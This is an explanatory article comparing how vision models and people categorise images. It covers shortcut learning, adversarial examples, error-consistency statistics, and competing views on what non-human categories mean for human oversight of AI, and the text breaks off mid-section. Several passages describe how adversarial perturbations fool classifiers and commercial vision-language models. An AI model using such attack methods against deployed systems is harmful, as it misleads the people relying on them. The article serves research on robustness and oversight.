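# Why non-human perceptual categories in AI matter for predictability and oversight

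## How a vision model sorts images, and how its categories are compared with ours

Image classification means assigning a picture one of a set of labels, such as "dog" or "bicycle". The programs that do it best are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers using examples. Radiologists use these programs to find bleeding in head scans, and driverless cars depend on them to recognise what is on the road. They usually label ordinary photographs as a person would.

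A perceptual category is the set of images that a person or a model groups under one label. A model's category "dog" can match a person's on almost every ordinary photograph but differ on other images, because the model may group images by cues that people do not use or cannot see. Some researchers argue that people cannot foresee or repair the failures of a system whose categories they do not share. Others think a good enough record of correct answers is all that trust requires.

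### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. A classifier is a model that takes these numbers and assigns the image one of a set of labels, usually with a confidence score for each label.

A neural network sorts images in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer holds one score per label. A formula called softmax turns these scores into confidences by raising the constant e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fish" become confidences of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The confidences always sum to 1, and the label with the highest confidence is the model's answer,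 as *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) sets out.

The formula doesn't guarantee that answers given with 67% confidence will be right about two-thirds of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) documented networks whose confidences did not match how often they were correct.

### What training leaves open

During training, an algorithm compares the network's confidences with the correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss. The usual loss is lowest when the network puts all its confidence on the correct label for every training image, as *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) explains. Because the loss depends only on the confidences, if every training photograph of a cow also has grass in it, a network that responds to the grass can have exactly the same loss as one that responds to the cow.

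In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: sorting by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. A person would use shape, but the network learned to use location. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance.

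Developers normally test a network on images they held back from training. That test could not have exposed the location rule, because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test sets, so any accidental pattern in one appears in the other. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise says that in current practice, average accuracy stays high through model selection and evaluation and overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

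A network's design favours some cues over others, so the cues it uses are not wholly arbitrary. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have used the location shortcut. But design and data together still leave a lot undecided. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights and other random parts of training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.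 A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers for about half the images.

So the training procedure did not determine which cues these networks would use, and the standard test could not distinguish the resulting networks. A larger network pretrained on 300 million images showed the same pattern.

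### How a vision-language model differs

A plain classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model takes both images and text, and either matches the two or answers in text. OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example of matching. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes it, CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and a second that turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and text belong together and less similar when they don't. Each training step amounts to picking the right text for each image out of 32,768 candidates.

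*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP's procedure for classifying photographs. The user writes the names of the possible classes. CLIP compares the image's list of numbers with each name's list, and softmax converts the similarities into confidences. The user can therefore choose the categories in ordinary words after training.

Other vision-language models write whole sentences. In LLaVA, for example, a small connecting layer passes the output of CLIP's image network to a language model, which processes the picture as if it were part of the text, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

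A model with an open vocabulary can connect the word "cow" to grass as easily as a plain classifier can connect label number 345 to it. The open-vocabulary model can also use cues in text, which a plain classifier cannot. *Chimera* (2025) found that open-source models, especially smaller ones, could answer some questions about a picture from the wording of the question and the answer options, without a valid picture.

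### Adversarial examples

The most vivid evidence that a model's categories can differ from a person's comes from adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered or built on purpose so that a model misclassifies them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave them their name. The standard definition has two conditions. Write *x* for the original image and *δ* for the change to its pixel values. Then *x + δ* is an adversarial example if

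1. the model's label for *x + δ* differs from its label for *x*, and
2. the size of *δ* is at most some small bound *ε*.

Researchers usually also require, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) does, that the model classified the original image correctly, since otherwise the change can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They measure the size of the change in several ways, commonly by the largest change to any single pixel value.

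The best-known adversarial example is a slightly altered photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reproduces it as the canonical example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and demonstrated it on GoogLeNet, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet. They calculated whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the classifier's loss, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. This is about the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the two images look the same to a person.

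Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of tiny changes to an image to the way those changes add up. In a simple weighted sum of 150,528 values, changing each value by 0.007 in the direction that its weight makes harmful shifts the total by about 1,054 times the average size of a weight, although no single pixel visibly changes.

The direction of a change to an image affects its classification far more than the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial changes on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet classification was still right about half the time. The adversarial changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the networks they targeted got none of those digits right.

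The second condition is an imperfect stand-in for whether a person would still give the image its old label, which is harder to define. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) acknowledges that such distances are a poor measure of what people find similar, since a slight rotation changes many pixel values but leaves the object easy to recognize. The mismatch can also run the other way. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes images altered so that a person's label changes but the model's does not, the opposite of the panda case.

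Current commercial systems are still vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), vision-language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

### Why equal accuracy does not show equal categories

Suppose a person and a model each label 1,000 photographs and each get 900 right. Both are 90% accurate, whether they mislabel the same 100 photographs or entirely different ones. But if their errors never overlap, the model correctly labels every photograph the person gets wrong, and vice versa, which suggests that they sort images differently.

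*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which is how much two observers' errors fall on the same images beyond the overlap expected from their accuracies alone. To measure it, researchers show people and models the same images. In the experiments the paper analysed, people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 broad categories such as "car" or "chair". The models used 1,000 finer labels, which the researchers grouped into the same 16 categories. A model's confidence in "dog", for example, was the average of its confidences in all the dog breeds.

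The measure uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Agreement means that both observers were right on an image or both were wrong. Two accurate observers will agree often by luck, so the formula subtracts the agreement that chance would yield and divides by the most that could remain:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person is right on 90% of images, a model is right on 80%, and they are both right or both wrong on 80%. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.74, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. Out of 100 images, both are right on 75, both are wrong on 5, only the person is right on 15, and only the model is right on 5.

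| | If errors were unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 5 |
| Only the model wrong | 18 | 15 |
| Only the person wrong | 8 | 5 |

Two fairly accurate observers would show nearly all of the observed 80% agreement even if their errors were unrelated. The evidence that they are alike is that they share three more errors than expected by chance.

A kappa of 1 means that the two observers err on exactly the same images, 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and negative values mean that they overlap less. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa can be read as the share of images on which one copies the other's success or failure, answering independently on the rest. This reading needs a correction when their accuracies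 differ. In the example above, the model behaves as if it copied the person's success or failure on a third of the images and was right 75% of the time on the others.

High error consistency is necessary for two observers to share a strategy, but it doesn't prove that they use the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which can produce identical output through quite different steps. Low consistency is more informative, with one qualification.

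However, kappa depends on how accurate the person and the model are. In the worked example, the person makes 10 errors per 100 images and the model makes 20, so at most 10 can coincide. Even if all 10 did, kappa would be just 0.62. For the same reason, a model that is much better than people at the task must score low. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off in detail. It has become a practical concern. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people and a range of models on distorted pictures, and the best models matched or beat the best people.

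Kappa breaks down as a measure when accuracy is near 100%. If both observers are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero. If only one is perfect, kappa is exactly 0 however the other performs, as Klein and colleagues prove. Just short of perfection, kappa depends on a few images. If two observers each get 98 of 100 images right, kappa is about −0.02 when they share no errors, 0.49 when they share one, and 1 when they share both. If both were 75% accurate, one more shared error would raise kappa by only about 0.05.

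Using more images reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 images, roughly the size of the gap that earlier work had reported between people and machines. The uncertainty was greatest when accuracy was near zero or perfect. They advise at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. When they reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 models, the overall gap between people and machines held up, but they could not distinguish any model from its neighbours in the ranking.

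People rarely misclassify clear photographs of everyday objects, so an experimenter who follows this advice has to make the task harder, usually by blurring, distorting or redrawing the pictures. Most published values of error consistency therefore come from out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those a model was trained on. These values are much weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, on which people and models both do well.

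### Anticipating, auditing and correcting

Whether a difference in categories matters for oversight depends on the overseer's task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation, and intervening when necessary, to reduce its risks. Three oversight tasks make different demands on a person's understanding.

Anticipating a failure means judging, before the model answers, whether it will get an image wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the task with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, so a passenger can predict its failures and keep it off mountain roads. For others, success and failure follow no simple pattern in the road or the weather, so a passenger can't choose when to rely on them.

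Auditing means finding out what causes a system's answers, including the right ones. *Model Science* (2025) describes a classifier that correctly recognised horses from a copyright tag on many of the horse photographs. Measuring its accuracy could not reveal this, so someone had to trace its answers back to the part of the image that produced them.

People can correct a single answer or the system itself. Gaube and colleagues give the examples of a radiologist who fixes an error in one patient's AI-generated report and a designer who monitors the system over many cases and eventually retrains it. The radiologist needs only to notice that the answer is wrong, but the designer needs to find a change that will prevent the next error.

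Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. A hospital could learn from its error records that the pneumonia classifier does badly on scans from new sites, and so expect errors there, without discovering the metal token. An auditor could discover the token and still be unable to fix the classifier. Retraining on scans with the token masked removes that shortcut, but D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs identical except for their random seed can rely on different shortcuts. The new network would therefore need its own audit.

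Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) groups the first two abilities under knowledge and the others under the power to act. A hospital can change its procedures to let a radiologist overrule a classifier. Helping the radiologist understand the system's limitations is harder if the classifier's answers depend on cues the radiologist cannot see.

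## Four views of what unfamiliar categories mean for oversight

People who accept that a classifier may use cues its overseers cannot see still disagree about how much this matters. Some think it undermines oversight. Others think that the difference between the classifier's cues and human ones is smaller than it looks, that it is irrelevant if the classifier has a good enough record, or that it makes the classifier more useful. A person could hold both of the last two views.

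### Unfamiliar categories weaken oversight

Many institutions have checks that suit human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that nobody operates on the wrong one, and count the instruments afterwards. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that such checks work because experience teaches everyone roughly when and where people go wrong. Human errors come at the edge of a person's knowledge, and they cluster, so one calculus mistake suggests that more will follow. People make more mistakes when they are tired, and they tend to say "I don't know" when a question is beyond them.

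Schneier and Sanders find none of these regularities in current AI systems. In their account, errors turn up at seemingly random times and across all topics, and a model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. It might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to slip up on calculus. They are writing mainly about language models, but a similar argument applies to image classifiers:

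1. People anticipate a system's errors by asking what they would find difficult themselves, and institutions put their checks where people usually err.
2. A classifier that relies on other cues will fail on some images that people find easy, and its confidence will give little warning.
3. People word their corrections in their own categories, so a correction can leave the classifier's real cue in place.

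Overseers will therefore foresee and repair fewer failures than they would with an equally accurate classifier that shared their categories.

Belief projection means predicting that a machine will see what one sees. The same assumption usually works between people. A passenger who sees a bus across the road can assume that the driver sees it too. It is riskier with a classifier. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a test of networks that correctly classified 70 to 80% of standard photographs. When the same kinds of object appeared from slightly unusual angles, most of the networks fell below 20%, although Wichmann and Geirhos found the published examples effortless to recognise. The experimenters had searched for troublesome angles, so failures would be rarer on a real road, but a passenger would have no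 reason to expect them.

Confidence scores don't reliably identify a network's errors. Wichmann and Geirhos cite a mathematical proof that networks using a very common nonlinear function are almost always overconfident on some of their errors.

A correction can miss the cause of an error. Suppose a farmer's drone counts cows but overlooks those on a beach. An engineer decides that the classifier can't recognize cows on beaches and adds 500 photographs of them to the training set. If the network had been relying on grass, it may now rely on grass or sand, and it will still overlook cows in snow. The engineer described the problem correctly but didn't identify the cue that caused it.

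The weakest part of Schneier and Sanders's case is their claim that AI errors don't cluster, which they don't support with measurements. The pneumonia classifier's errors did cluster, at hospitals that were new to it. But their argument still holds if errors cluster in places where people wouldn't think to look.

Schneier and Sanders also grant that some AI errors are more human than they first appear. Rewording a question can change a language model's answer, but rewording a poll question changes people's answers too. They suggest research into training models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily. They also suggest research into new checks, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a human expert wouldn't tolerate. The equivalent for a classifier would be to run it on several crops or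 rotations of one picture. If such checks catch most errors, unfamiliar categories make oversight more work but still possible. In the meantime, Schneier and Sanders would confine AI decision-making to applications that suit the systems' abilities.

### The gap is shallower than it looks

When psychologists show babies an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface, as though it surprised them. Babies seem to know that unsupported things fall, but their clumsiness hides this when they drop their toys. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should likewise allow that a machine may be more capable than its performance suggests.

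The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction behind this argument. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone asks it to show that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident knows the right form, so this is a failure of performance. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the competence. Firestone, a psychologist, applies the distinction to image classifiers:

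1. A system's behaviour depends on what it has learned, but also on what information reaches it and which answers it may give.
2. People and classifiers differ greatly in both respects.
3. In several cases, an apparently deep difference between them shrank or vanished once researchers allowed for such limits.

A bizarre mistake is therefore weak evidence of alien categories until someone has ruled out these more superficial explanations.

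Eyesight is one such limit. A classifier receives the exact numbers in an image file, while a person sees light from a screen through an eye that is sharp only at the centre of its gaze. Firestone notes that some adversarial changes are too small to alter a single bit on an ordinary 8-bit display, so they never reach the viewer. People's failure to react to these changes is therefore not evidence about human concepts.

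The permitted answers can also make people and machines respond differently. A classifier trained on ImageNet has to choose one of its fixed labels. If it receives a meaningless pattern of black and white bars, it can't output "bars that look a bit like a crossword", and "crossword puzzle" may be the best label it has. Even two people can give different answers without seeing differently. Firestone suggests that one person looking at Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and another "marble", though each might have given the other's answer second.

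Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. In experiments on adversarial images, people and networks agreed more when the networks received images through a simulated retina, or when people had to choose from the networks' labels. Work on small patches of photographs illustrates the third approach. People can recognise an aeroplane from a patch that shows its cockpit and a wheel, but almost all fail when the patch is slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which had been chosen by testing people. This suggested that networks recognise objects by a fundamentally different process, but when other researchers chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy fell as sharply as people's had. The patches that worked best for the network still differed from those that worked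 best for people, so the two still relied on somewhat different cues.

Firestone's paper is about the study of minds and doesn't discuss oversight. Its argument matters for oversight because limits are often easier to change than categories. A designer can blur out detail that people can't see, or add "none of these" to the list of labels. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models, with the aim of comparing their capacities fairly with human ones.

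Some differences between people and networks remain even when the comparison is fair. Researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them performed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing useful after a million. Firestone concludes that this difference is real, since neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain it. But it may hold only for that kind of network. Wichmann and Geirhos warn that failing to train a handful of networks on a task can't show that no network could learn it.

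Wichmann and Geirhos also think that adversarial examples reveal a deep difference between networks and people, because people probably have no equivalent. They apply the same definition to both, and stress that an attacker must be able to start from any image and, in a targeted attack, choose the new answer in advance. They changed each pixel in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of the full range, and a standard network labelled the altered versions a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change within the same bound would make a person see a crocodile. They say they would love to be proved wrong, and specify a test in which people look straight at the altered picture for at least a tenth to a fifth of a second, then choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

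By this standard, merely difficult pictures, visual illusions and ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck, do not count. These are all special images, whereas someone attacking a network can start from any photograph. Wichmann and Geirhos expect people to be immune to such attacks because they recognise objects largely by shape, which tiny changes to pixels can't alter much.

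The conjecture is hard to test. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a network's answer, but nobody can do this for a brain, so we know of no human examples partly because we lack ways to look for them. Firestone could also reply that a 1% change is barely visible and that the eye may filter it out before it can fool the mind. For an overseer, though, it may not matter whether the eye or the mind is responsible, because someone who can't see the alteration won't notice the attack.

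### Measured reliability is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, doctors used the drug because they had seen its results.

A convincing mechanism, by contrast, can mislead doctors. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy over less drastic operations for breast cancer because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. So in medicine, evidence that a treatment works often deserves more trust than the theory of why it should.

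The same reasoning applies to classifiers:

1. If a process usually gives correct answers, we have good grounds to believe its next answer, even if we can't follow its steps.
2. Tests and experience can show, from outside, that a process usually gives correct answers.

An overseer therefore needs good evidence that a classifier is reliable, but doesn't need to share its categories.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, worked out a detailed version of this argument for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could check. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup that a bad machine made by luck is a poor guide to tomorrow's coffee, but if the machine is reliable, tomorrow's cup will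 probably be good too, whether or not the drinker understands the machine.

Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek's version, which they call computational reliabilism, is stricter: a researcher must be able to give reasons for trusting the methods that vouch for a simulation. They discuss four sources of such reasons:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, while validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
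- Robustness analysis asks whether models with different structures give the same result. In one case, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individuals and the other tracking regional populations, agreed closely on its timing. They differed by 5 to 10% on the share of people affected.
- The history of a technique shows where it has succeeded and failed before.
- Experts judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source on its own.

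Each method needs other methods to vouch for it in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

A system can score highly on a test without being reliable in this sense. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a 2016 network that sorted identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its developers used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. When the developers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original result was not simply due to the network being able to fit any labels.

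Durán still considers the system unreliable. A high score doesn't show that a face reveals criminality, and developers can raise a score by selecting the data and tuning the settings. Durán's account of reliability therefore also covers the competence of the experts involved and the scientific practices behind a system.

This makes the position more credible but also closer to the one it opposes. To doubt the photograph test, a critic has to ask what the network might have been responding to, which is a question about its categories. The pneumonia classifier better supports relying on measurement alone, because tests at new hospitals were enough to reveal its problem. Crash rates could similarly reveal problems with driverless cars. Such evidence is reliable only to the extent that the test conditions match the conditions of use.

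Insisting on shared categories can also do harm. If a hospital chooses a less accurate classifier because its doctors find it easier to follow, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis they would otherwise have avoided. Supporters of measured reliability want to know how that choice benefits those patients.

Doctors may make better use of a system they partly understand. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends explanations that only approximate how a system reached its output. A method called LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single case. It might show that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a diagnosis of flu. According to the article, such approximations can improve users' working understanding of the system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. If so, hospitals should measure the accuracy of the doctor and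 the classifier together.

### Different mistakes are useful

A second radiologist who overlooked exactly the same tumours as the first would be no help. A classifier that errs on different scans might be, even if it were less accurate overall. The argument for valuing the difference runs as follows:

1. A second observer can catch an error only by not making it too.
2. Observers who rely on different cues tend to share fewer errors.
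3. Some of the cues that people can't see reflect real patterns in the world.

Training a classifier to sort images exactly as people do would therefore make the classifier and people less able to catch each other's mistakes.

In the worked example of error consistency, the person was wrong on 10 of 100 images and the model on 20. If there are only two labels, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The fewer errors they share, the more reliable their agreement is, and the easier it is for the pair to beat the person working alone.

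| Errors they share | Error rate when they agree | Disagreements | Disagreements the pair must settle correctly to beat the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 | more than 67% |
| 2 (as chance predicts) | 2.7% | 26 | more than 69% |
| 5 (as in the example) | 6.3% | 20 | more than 75% |
| 10 (the most possible) | 11.1% | 10 | impossible |

Researchers call it complementarity when a human-AI team is more accurate than either member alone. The pair makes 10 errors if the person always sticks to their own answer, however different the model is, and 20 if the person always defers. To do better than either, somebody has to be able to tell which answer is right, and that is harder when the model relies on a cue the person can't see.

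Wichmann and Geirhos describe a thought experiment that shows how far the difference between people and networks might extend. Researchers could collect images that people recognise easily but on which networks have 0% accuracy, and distorted images on which people do consistently badly and networks do extremely well. Wichmann and Geirhos take this as evidence that networks are not yet adequate models of human vision. For someone choosing a second reader, the networks' success on the distorted images would be a reason to pick one.

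All this assumes that the unfamiliar cues are worth having, an assumption Buckner (2020) addresses in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Many discussions treat the cues behind adversarial examples either as noise, which a network should ignore, or as real features of the objects. Buckner, a philosopher, adds a third category, artefacts, which are patterns that arise when a particular way of processing information interacts with the world. An artefact can help predict something without being a property of that thing.

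Lens flare, for example, can leave a bright streak across a photograph. The streak gives some information about where the light came from, but it also depends on the lens and was not in the scene. Buckner gives another example from cycling in Germany. On sunny days, light flickering through the trees of one forest set off a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of vision. Since this happened nowhere else during that stay, the aura was a perfect sign of being in the forest, even though it was not part of the forest.

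Other cues may be real but invisible to us. Many birds have a type of colour receptor that people lack, so plumage that looks dull to us can have strong contrasts for another bird. Someone trying to explain how the birds choose mates would be wrong to dismiss those contrasts because people can't see them. Buckner points out that human perception evolved for the problems our ancestors faced, which didn't include predicting how proteins fold.

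The distinction matters to an overseer because an artefact is useful only while the conditions that produce it last. The aura would no longer be a reliable sign of the forest if the cyclist took migraine medication or started riding past flickering lights elsewhere. A classifier that depended on an artefact could likewise lose accuracy after a change of camera or software, even if the objects stayed the same.

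Buckner suggests several ways to distinguish artefacts from real patterns. Researchers could classify the cues and find out which network designs produce which types. They could train very different systems on the same data, since a cue that appears in all of them is less likely to come from any one method. They could also intervene, since altering a real cause should alter its effects, while removing an artefact changes nothing in the world being observed. None of these is straightforward. Researchers need to know which design choices produce which cues before they can tell what to vary between the systems. Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on the purpose. For example, a film director may deliberately add the kind of lens flare that would spoil a photograph.

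These are proposals for research. Buckner does not claim to know which of an actual classifier's cues are real patterns, so the case for preserving unfamiliar categories still needs evidence from specific tasks.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on questions that experiments can help to answer:

1. How far apart are human and machine categories in current models? If the latest models err on much the same images as people do, there is less to worry about and less to gain.
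2. What are the cues that tiny changes to an image can reverse, and why do models use them? Removing real patterns would cost accuracy on ordinary images, while removing accidents of training might cost very little.
3. Can people perceive the cues in adversarial images? Firestone's argument gains support if they can under fair conditions.
4. Can people predict which images a model will get wrong? If they learn to do so with a little practice, Schneier and Sanders's concern becomes much less serious.
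5. Can overseers find and correct features that have no human name? If they can, they may not need to share a model's categories to repair it.
6. Can training bring a model's categories closer to human ones, and what does this do to its accuracy?
7. Does a good record in testing predict reliable behaviour in use? Durán's approach needs evidence that carries over to new conditions.
8. Do different mistakes make human-AI teams more accurate in practice, or do people fail to recognise when the model is right?
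9. Do capable learners converge on human abstractions? If they do, unfamiliar categories may become rarer as models improve, and so may the benefits of a second observer who sees things differently.

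## How far apart human and machine categories are in current models

The newest models label and describe ordinary pictures about as well as people do. On most harder tests, though, people's errors are still more like each other's than like a model's. A few recent models have matched people on one small test, but how human-like a model seems depends heavily on the task.

### Texture and shape

For several years, many researchers summed up the difference by saying that people recognise objects by shape and convolutional networks by texture. The claim comes from a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and others, who made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People tended to label these pictures by shape, and networks trained on ImageNet by texture.

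Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the pictures and the procedure exaggerated the contrast between people and networks. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to respond to. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

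Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each photograph into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt the shapes of an object's parts. They smoothed away fine detail to weaken texture while keeping most edges. Twenty people and 12 networks labelled the altered photographs. The table gives accuracy on these photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

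| | After shuffling small squares | After smoothing texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network), basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 76% | 95% |

ResNet-50 performed badly on the shuffled squares and well on the smoothed images, the opposite of what would be expected from a network that relied mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape (the outlines of parts) and that better training reduces this reliance.

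Their method has weaknesses too. Shuffling creates false edges between squares, which might confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. CLIP and people had similar accuracy, but they may have failed on different photographs.

The cues a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that the same network design relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. An auditor who has learned what a network uses to recognise dogs therefore can't assume that a similar network uses the same cues to classify skin lesions.

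### Errors on distorted pictures

Error consistency can detect differences that such averages hide, because it depends on which images each observer gets wrong. Li and colleagues used it to compare people with models trained on huge collections of web images. Those collections already include blurred and noisy images, so the researchers invented six distortions that are rare online. One scatters up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over the picture, and another brightens and darkens alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern.

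The best model tested averaged 67.5% across the six distortions, while the best human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2%. The gap varied widely. The model scored 97% on the checkerboard pictures, where the best person scored 63%, but only 49% on pictures rebuilt as mosaics of other photographs, where the best person scored 58%.

Error consistency between models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 in the paper's chart, although its main text gives 0 to 0.4. Older models had scored in a similar range on other pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. They suspect that some models recognise the patch-covered pictures from the parts of the background that are still visible.

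That conclusion is hard to check from these numbers alone. Each picture had only one person's answer, so the researchers couldn't measure how consistent people were with one another. The accuracy gap also caps the best model's score at about 0.60, since people averaged only 47% accuracy in this experiment.

Mixing mild and severe distortions, by contrast, raises the score. Suppose a person and a model each get 95% of mildly distorted pictures right and 20% of severely distorted ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group. If half the pictures are mild and half severe, their overall error consistency is about 0.58, only because both make more errors on severe distortions. Li and colleagues appear to have pooled pictures in this way, so even their higher scores may be partly due to this mixing.

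Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, avoid this by grouping distortions according to how hard people find them. They took existing laboratory data on 65 conditions, each a type of distortion at a particular strength, and gave every condition a score:

score = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on undistorted images) / standard deviation of logit accuracy on undistorted images

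The logit of an accuracy *a* is ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which stretches the scale near 100%, where most results on undistorted images lie. The mean logit on these images was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that cut people's accuracy to 70%, a logit of 0.85, would therefore score about −4.6, meaning 4.6 standard deviations below the mean. Quite different distortions can have similar scores. For instance, removing a certain amount of fine detail was about as disruptive as removing a certain amount of coarse structure.

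The scores fell into four groups by difficulty. Xu and colleagues set aside the hardest group, in which people were only guessing, and compared 31 models with people on moderate and hard distortions. For almost every model, people's errors matched other people's more closely than they matched the model's. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. On moderate distortions, convolutional networks came closer to people than did vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. On hard distortions, vision transformers came closer. The paper's introduction reverses this comparison, but its abstract and results section both report it as described here.

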